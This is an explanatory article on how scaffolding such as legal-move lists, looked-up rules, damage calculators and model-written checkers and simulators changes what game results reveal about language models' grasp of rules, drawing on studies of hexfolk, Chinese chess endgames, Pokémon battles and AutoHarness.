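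Before the test games, Lucca recorded the questions and the expected results. Lucca expected the free models to give invalid answers 10 to 50% of the time and the restricted models to beat a player that chose legal actions at random, but neither expectation held.

The free models gave invalid answers in 98% of their decisions and lost every game against the random player. The 98% includes both format errors and illegal actions, but in many cases the models broke a rule that was in the prompt. A city can train a unit only if its tile is empty, and attempts to train in an occupied city made up 75% of Llama's invalid answers and 43% of Ministral's. The models may have overlooked the unit already there, which would be a state error, or failed to apply the rule.

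The 98% probably overstates how many different mistakes the models made. An invalid answer ended the turn, so a unit blocking the city usually stayed there, and the model faced almost the same situation in the next round. One misunderstanding could therefore be counted up to 30 times in a game.

The restricted models made no invalid moves in about 13,700 decisions, but they still lost all 100 games against a program that follows a short list of priorities, such as capturing cities and attacking when it can win. The table shows their results against the random player, and those of two models that Lucca ran locally. Each row covers 50 games, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

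| Restricted model | Model wins | Random player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% (4.3–21.4) | 74% (60.4–84.1) |
| Ministral 3B | 2% (0.4–10.5) | 94% (83.8–97.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local | 4% (1.1–13.5) | 60% (46.2–72.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, local | 30% (19.1–43.8) | 40% (27.6–53.8) |
| Llama, local, shuffled list | 18% (9.8–30.8) | 40% (27.6–53.8) |
| Qwen, local, shuffled list | 22% (12.8–35.2) | 56% (42.3–68.8) |

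Three of the four models in the original order did clearly worse than random. The fourth, Qwen, is too close to call.

The order of the list doesn't explain why the models played so badly. "End turn" always came last, and the models strongly favored certain positions. Against the random player, the local Llama chose the first option in 66% of its decisions, compared with 27% for a uniform choice. When Lucca shuffled the list, Llama won 9 games instead of 2, and Qwen won 11 instead of 15. Llama's improvement is of borderline statistical significance, and neither model beat the random player.

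Llama still chose the first option 62% of the time after the options were shuffled. A model that mostly picks the first move from a list of legal moves will play legally all game without using the rules.

Short turns may explain part of the poor play, a hypothesis Lucca formed after seeing the results. A hexfolk player can take several actions before ending a turn, and the random player took 2.8 on average. The hosted Llama took 0.9 and Ministral 0.4, and both left much of their money unspent. The game rewards expansion, so a player that does almost nothing loses even to one that acts at random. But the local Qwen took 2.7 actions per turn and still didn't beat the random player, so it must have chosen its actions badly.

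The study didn't test any frontier model, so it doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would play. It did include two *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They also couldn't make illegal moves, and both beat the random player, one in 80% of games and the other in all 50. A model limited to legal moves can play worse than random or far better.

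### Concealment or a different ability?

Restricting a model to legal moves can conceal its failure to follow a rule. When Llama wrote its own actions in hexfolk, it kept breaking a rule in its prompt. Someone who saw only its illegal-move rate under the restriction would conclude that it had mastered the game, but the restriction only removed the opportunity to break that rule and didn't teach the rule to the model.

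Playing legally and playing well are different abilities. Most people who have just learned chess make legal moves and lose. In Hexfolk, one program tries every legal action on a copy of the game and takes the one with the best immediate result. It has the exact rules, yet it lost to the simple list of priorities in 69% of 200 games. So the restricted models' losses don't show that they were ignorant of the rules.

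This reply is right, and it means that win rates can't settle the matter. Questions about the rules and the state could, but the hexfolk study didn't include any. An experimenter could ask the restricted Llama whether an occupied city can train a unit, or could add some illegal actions to the list and count how often the model picks them, which would make the illegal-move rate informative again.

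A stronger argument that lists leave out something important is that they cover only the current move, while a player who plans ahead has to know what will be legal after that move and the opponent's reply. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested this with 12 models on 119 Chinese chess endgames that the model could win by force. The prompt showed the board and the legal moves at every turn. The model could also write out a sequence of moves for both sides and have a program check whether it was legal.

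Single-move sequences were legal 96.3% of the time. Sequences of three or four moves were legal throughout only 47.6% of the time, and those of five to eight moves 37.4%. Longer sequences offer more chances for error, and some models wrote longer ones than others, so the drop doesn't measure a single model's decline. It does show that errors in rules, state or inference were still common one or two moves beyond the list, and a count of illegal moves actually played would miss these errors.

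For the strongest models in that study, though, the list made little difference. Chai and colleagues also ran the endgames without the list, the updated board or the tool for testing sequences. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost fewer than 1% of those games through invalid or missing moves, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 1.1%. Mistral Large 3 lost 93.8% that way, compared with 1.1% when it had the aids.

Mistral's collapse is hard to interpret because the prompt changed too. The prompt without aids described the standard opening position, although the first message showed the actual endgame position. Across all 12 models, 70.5% of the rejected first-turn moves would have been legal only in the standard opening. Many of these were state errors that the prompt made more likely.

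Chai and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same prompt in both conditions, using positions that each of the two best models had won before. GPT-5.5 won 39.7% of games with all the aids and 38.1% with none, while Gemini won 48.3% with them and 41.7% without. Over the full set of endgames, Gemini had won only 22.1% with the aids and GPT-5.5 9.0%. These models mostly lacked the ability to find a forced win against a strong opponent, which a list of legal moves can't supply.

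### Taking the list away

A list can also help a model learn. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on chess with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good moves. Neither model made meaningful progress unless the prompt included the legal moves. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a model trained on noughts and crosses reached an average return of 0.75 with the list and 0.45 without it. This is probably because a model that rarely finds a legal move gets little feedback about which moves are good.

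A model trained this way may learn to choose from a list without learning which moves belong on it. The only way to find out is to test it without the list. On the fixed positions without a list, training raised Qwen3-8B-Chess's share of legal moves from 9.8% to 87.6%, and the share of correct moves in its answers about individual pieces rose from 14% to 53%. The training therefore fixed some of the weakness in the model itself, but in full games without the list, 30.7% of its replies were still illegal moves.

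## Looked-up rules, checking programs and model-written code

A model given a list of legal moves must still read the position and choose a good move. Other scaffolds do more, and some leave the model with nothing to do once the game begins. A win is then weaker evidence that the model can apply the rules, so it's important to know which jobs the software does.

| Job | What the software does | What it leaves to the model |
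|---|---|---|
| Recalling rules | Puts the relevant rules in the prompt | Reading the state, applying the rules and choosing |
| Reading the state | Copies health, positions and items from the game's memory into the prompt | Applying the rules and choosing |
| Checking a move | Rejects an illegal move and asks for another | Proposing moves and judging which is best |
| Simulating the game | Works out what would happen after a move | Judging the outcomes |
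| Choosing the move | Picks the move itself | Nothing during play |

Most systems combine several of these jobs. If the language model wrote the software before the game, that program is evidence about what the model can do with the rules.

### Type relations in the prompt

In early 2024, Hu and colleagues found gaps in GPT-4's knowledge of the Pokémon type chart, then added three kinds of information to its prompt during battles. The experiment is still useful because it separates these kinds of help.

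- **Feedback** reported what had happened in earlier turns, such as how much health an attack removed, whether it was super-effective or useless, and which side moved first.
- **Type relations** stated which types each creature was strong against and weak to.
- **Effects** described what each move and special ability does. With this help, GPT-4 used a move called Magnet Rise to protect its Klefki from an opponent's Ground attacks.

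GPT-4 fought 100 battles against the same scripted bot in each condition. The 95% confidence intervals below are based on that sample size.

| Added to the prompt | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 18–35% |
| Feedback | 36% | 27–46% |
| Feedback and effects | 40% | 31–50% |
| Feedback and type relations | 55% | 45–64% |
| All three | 58% | 48–67% |

Adding type relations raised the win rate the most, by 19 percentage points over feedback alone. The interval is about 5 to 33 points, so type relations very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 10-point gain from feedback and the 3-point gain from adding effects to type relations could each be due to chance.

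The jump suggests that many of GPT-4's losses involved type relations that it had wrong or didn't use. State errors about types are a less likely cause, because the original prompt already gave the types of the creatures and moves. But the added sentences both supplied the rule and applied it to the creatures in the battle, so GPT-4 no longer had to find the right cells of the type chart and combine them. The gain could therefore come from fewer rule errors, fewer inference errors or both. A comparison with a prompt that included the whole type chart, which would have supplied the rules without applying them, could have separated the two.

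Feedback also supplies rules, but only after a move. A report that an attack had no effect gives the model one cell of the type chart, or the effect of a special ability. This can stop the model from repeating a useless attack, but Hu and colleagues point out that a Grass creature facing a Fire one may faint before any feedback arrives.

Looked-up rules can mislead a model if their text contains errors. The paper's sample sentence describes Charizard, a Fire and Flying creature, as "weak to the fire-type moves", which actually do half damage to it. The mistake is probably in the paper rather than the software, but in a prompt it would give the model a false rule.

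### Handing the damage to a calculator

*Porimon* (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, September 2026) builds on PokéLLMon, the system by Hu and colleagues, and sends each available move to a damage calculator that Pokémon players already use. The prompt then gives a range of damage for each move, since the game includes some randomness. The model no longer has to multiply type values or estimate the effect of a creature's attack and defence. The prompt also describes abilities and the items that creatures carry.

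Porimon and the PokéLLMon players it faced all used GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off. Each pair of players fought 500 battles. After tuning, two versions of Porimon beat the PokéLLMon player by a modest but statistically significant margin. The estimated difference in strength corresponds to winning about 55% of battles.

It's less clear how much the calculator contributed. In the main tournament, removing the calculator and the other new information made no significant difference. In a separate tournament between three versions of Porimon, the full version did significantly better than the one without these additions. A third version, which kept the additions but left out the type relations and move descriptions from PokéLLMon, was not clearly worse than the full one. This makes sense if the damage ranges already contain most of what a player needs to know about types. However, the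 experiment doesn't test the calculator separately from the information about abilities and items.

Porimon gives the model only one attempt at each decision. If the answer is invalid, the software falls back on the move with the highest base power, or on a random replacement if a creature has fainted. A player that always used the most powerful move won only 10% of its battles in Hu and colleagues' tests. Some of the difference between two Porimon players could therefore come from format errors, and counting fallback moves would help to rule this out.

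### A checker that the model writes

People wrote the damage calculator. In AutoHarness, from March 2026, the language model writes its own software. Lou and colleagues wanted to prevent the illegal moves behind 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition, without writing a new checker by hand for every game. Their method works like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a description of the game and of the format for moves, and writes two functions in Python. One proposes a move for a given board, and the other returns true or false for whether a given move is legal.
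2. The code plays ten copies of the game in parallel for up to 1,000 steps. The engine ends a run as soon as the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
3. The software collects up to five failures with their error messages, and the model rewrites the code. If the checking function had approved the illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it had correctly rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposes moves.
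4. The software keeps the different versions in a tree and chooses which one to revise next by *Thompson sampling*. This method usually picks versions with a high rate of legal moves but sometimes tries less-tested ones, which might turn out better.
5. The process stops when every move is legal or time runs out.

During a real game, Gemini chooses a move and the checking function tests it. If the function rejects the move, the software prompts Gemini again with a warning that the move was illegal.

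The researchers removed lists of legal moves from the games' prompts so the code couldn't copy them. In new test runs, the code made only legal moves in all 145 games. Many are versions of the same game, and 13 are variants of one simple dice game. Chess took 64 learning steps, compared with an average of 14.5 for the 32 games the researchers chose for further evaluation.

The number of steps is a poor measure of how hard the rules are. Two other versions of chess took 16 and 19 steps. One small version of the board game Breakthrough took 136, while an even smaller one took five. Much of this variation is probably due to luck in what code the model wrote.

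The 100% figure also reflects only whether the code proposes illegal moves, not whether the checker wrongly rejects legal ones. A chess program that had no rule for castling could score 100%, because a player who can castle always has another legal move. An experimenter could look for such omissions by running the checker on every conceivable move in a position and comparing the results with the engine's list of legal moves.

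The checker also did not always prevent illegal moves in real play. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker still made some illegal moves in seven of 16 one-player games. With the checker, its legal-move rate rose from 68% to 98% in Peg Jump and from 85% to 97% in the Fifteen Puzzle. One possible reason for the remaining illegal moves is that the code proposed the moves in the test runs, while the language model proposed them in real games. The model may have tried kinds of illegal move that did not appear in the test runs.

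### Better results with a checker, and without the model

Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no checker, and lost 38.2%. Pro also made illegal moves in some of the one-player games, and in Minesweeper almost a fifth of its moves were illegal. Giving both models a checker would show whether Flash played better or only broke fewer rules.

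The comparison with plain Flash is cleaner because both sides use the same language model. The version with the checker won 64.8% of those games. Since the checker doesn't recommend good moves, most of the gain presumably came from avoiding illegal ones.

Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that choose every move without using a language model during play. For this version, the search rewarded good results as well as legal moves. The programs made no illegal moves. On the 16 one-player games, they averaged a score of 0.870 out of 1, against 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high level of thinking. The gap between the programs and GPT-5.2 is too small to show that the programs play better, because GPT-5.2 played each game only five times at that setting and did better than the programs in five games and worse in three.

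When the Minesweeper program has to guess, it assumes that the board has ten mines, which is common for an eight-by-eight board according to a comment in the code. If the actual game used another number, the program would have a variant rule built in. The engine would never report an error, because feedback on legality corrects only false rules that lead to illegal moves, and a wrong estimate of the risk still leads to a legal move.

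### A whole game in code

A legality checker covers only part of a game's rules. *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, published in October 2025, has Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator of the entire game, including what each move does, when the game ends and who wins. During play, a tree search chooses the moves instead of the language model. Before each move, it plays out 1,000 possible continuations in the simulator, concentrating on those that have gone well.

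The model writes a simulator using the written rules and records of five games between random players. The software turns every step in these records into tests that check, among other things, whether the simulator gives the right next state and treats the right moves as legal. The model then corrects its code until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

This approach matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini chose its moves by reasoning alone. In the five games without hidden information, it did about as well as the same search using the true rules, so any remaining errors in the code did little harm.

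The games with hidden cards or other private information were harder to simulate. The table shows how much of the code's behaviour was correct on the tests used to write it and on steps from 100 new games.

| Game | Invented for the study | Average calls to the model | Original tests passed | Correct in new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | no | 4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Quadranto | yes | 6 | 100% | 100% |
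| Bargaining | no | 23 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of war | yes | 144 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | no | 500 | 78% | 75% |

Gin rummy is the only failure of this kind, and the researchers blame its scoring, which has several stages, each with its own conditions. The model needed about six calls for Quadranto, a new game, but still had errors after 500 calls for gin rummy, which people have written about for decades. In this small comparison, how complicated the rules were mattered more than how familiar the game was.

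The simulator still beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at gin rummy, but only because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited. Good match results therefore don't guarantee that the code implements the rules correctly.

### What working code shows about the model

Writing a correct program is good evidence that a model can use the rules. The program has to work in positions the model has never seen, so remembering typical moves isn't enough. The published part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's chess checker, for example, has separate code for how pawns, knights, kings and the other pieces attack a square. If a model that can write this still moves a bishop through a pawn, the mistake is more likely to be a state or inference error than an invented rule.

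The main objection is that Gemini had help. It received a description of each game and repeated feedback from the engine on where its code had failed. The chess program took 64 steps, with up to five failures at each, so it could have had more than 300 corrections. The search also discarded versions that worked badly. The finished code is therefore the joint result of Gemini and the engine, and may greatly overstate what Gemini could have written without corrections.

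But corrections may not teach a model rules it lacks very well. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4 models write simulators for a small war game from a description that omitted one rule. The models coded the rules they were given correctly but didn't infer the missing one from examples, even when the examples were chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín describes this as translating rules rather than inferring them. If this also holds for AutoHarness, most of the engine's corrections probably fixed bugs or reminded the model of rules it already knew. This is tentative because chess is far more familiar than the war game and the experiments used a single family of models.

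Scoring the first version of each program, before any feedback from the engine, would be the most direct way to settle the question. More than 30 of the 145 games in AutoHarness needed only one learning step, so in simple games the model could write working code with little or no correction. For chess, the difference between the first and last versions' scores would show how much the engine's feedback helped.

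Even a perfect program fixes the system without improving the language model itself. Lou and colleagues hope to train the model to do what the programs do, but they haven't done so yet.

### Rules that the tests miss

The tree search relies entirely on the simulator for the rules, so an error in the code becomes an invented rule that the search follows. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which trains smaller models to write these simulators, also treats correct code as a requirement for strong play. Code that passes a set of tests may still contain errors in rules that never came up in them.

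The rule that Aguilar Martín left out breaks ties by counting material when a game reaches its maximum length. It decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator without the rule passed every test based on random games and was right about more than 98% of the states that the search considered. Yet a player without the rule won only 40.4% of its games against one that had it, compared with about half if both had the correct rules.

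Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a missing rule:

harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here *r* is the chance that a random game involves the rule, *N* is the number of games in the test, and the play cost is how much the missing rule lowers the win rate. The second factor is the chance that no test game involves the rule. With *r* at 2.5%, a test of five games misses the rule 88% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. The measured play cost was 9.1 percentage points, so the expected harm is about 8 points with five games and 0.7 with 100.

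The formula assumes that a model will fix the code once a test reveals the problem. Since the GPT-5.4 models often couldn't, even a large test may only show people that something is wrong. In that case, adding the missing rule to the description is a better fix than collecting more examples.

Testing still provides some information about situations that didn't come up. If a finished program passes *N* new, independent random games without an error, we can be 95% confident that it makes errors in fewer than about 3/*N* of such games, or 0.15% when *N* is 2,000. This limit applies only to random play, because a skilled opponent may reach the faulty part of the program in every game.

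Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show the worst case. A deliberately faulty program for working out the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player revealed four errors. Test games should therefore include strong play as well as random moves, although strong players may also avoid some rules entirely.

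### Jev and Pokémon Red

A scaffold can also help a model finish a game whose rules it may barely know. In September 2026, Jev, a decision model like the two in the hexfolk study, finished Pokémon Red in under a week, as Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*. Jev is documented by its developer as unable to count or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026).

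The software around Jev handled most of the tasks that would normally test knowledge of the game. It read the state from the game's memory, supplied the type match-ups and found routes across the map. Jev then picked from a list of choices. When it got stuck, Claude Opus 5, a language model, coached it through. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the developer, Christian Mathiesen, acknowledges that Jev knew where to go next only because it had a guide. Mathiesen's company sells software that guides users through products, so this claim is partly an advertisement, but it fits what we know about the system.

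The run shows that this combination of software and models can finish the game. It doesn't show that Jev has learned the type chart, can track the state or could find its way to the next town. It also isn't a fair comparison with language models that spent months playing Pokémon games, unless they had equally helpful software. To find out how much Jev contributed, someone could run the same software with a player that picks from the list at random, then with one that always picks the attack with the best type match-up.

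Jev did much worse on a poker problem where the software left it to compare two hands. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave it a straight and told it the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush. A flush beats a straight, but in all five runs Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything. The software had already calculated the odds and the rank of Jev's own hand, so an arithmetic error is unlikely. Jev may have had the ranking of hands wrong or failed to recognise the flush. The five runs don't show which, because they all used the same cards, but a multiple-choice question about which hand ranks higher could.
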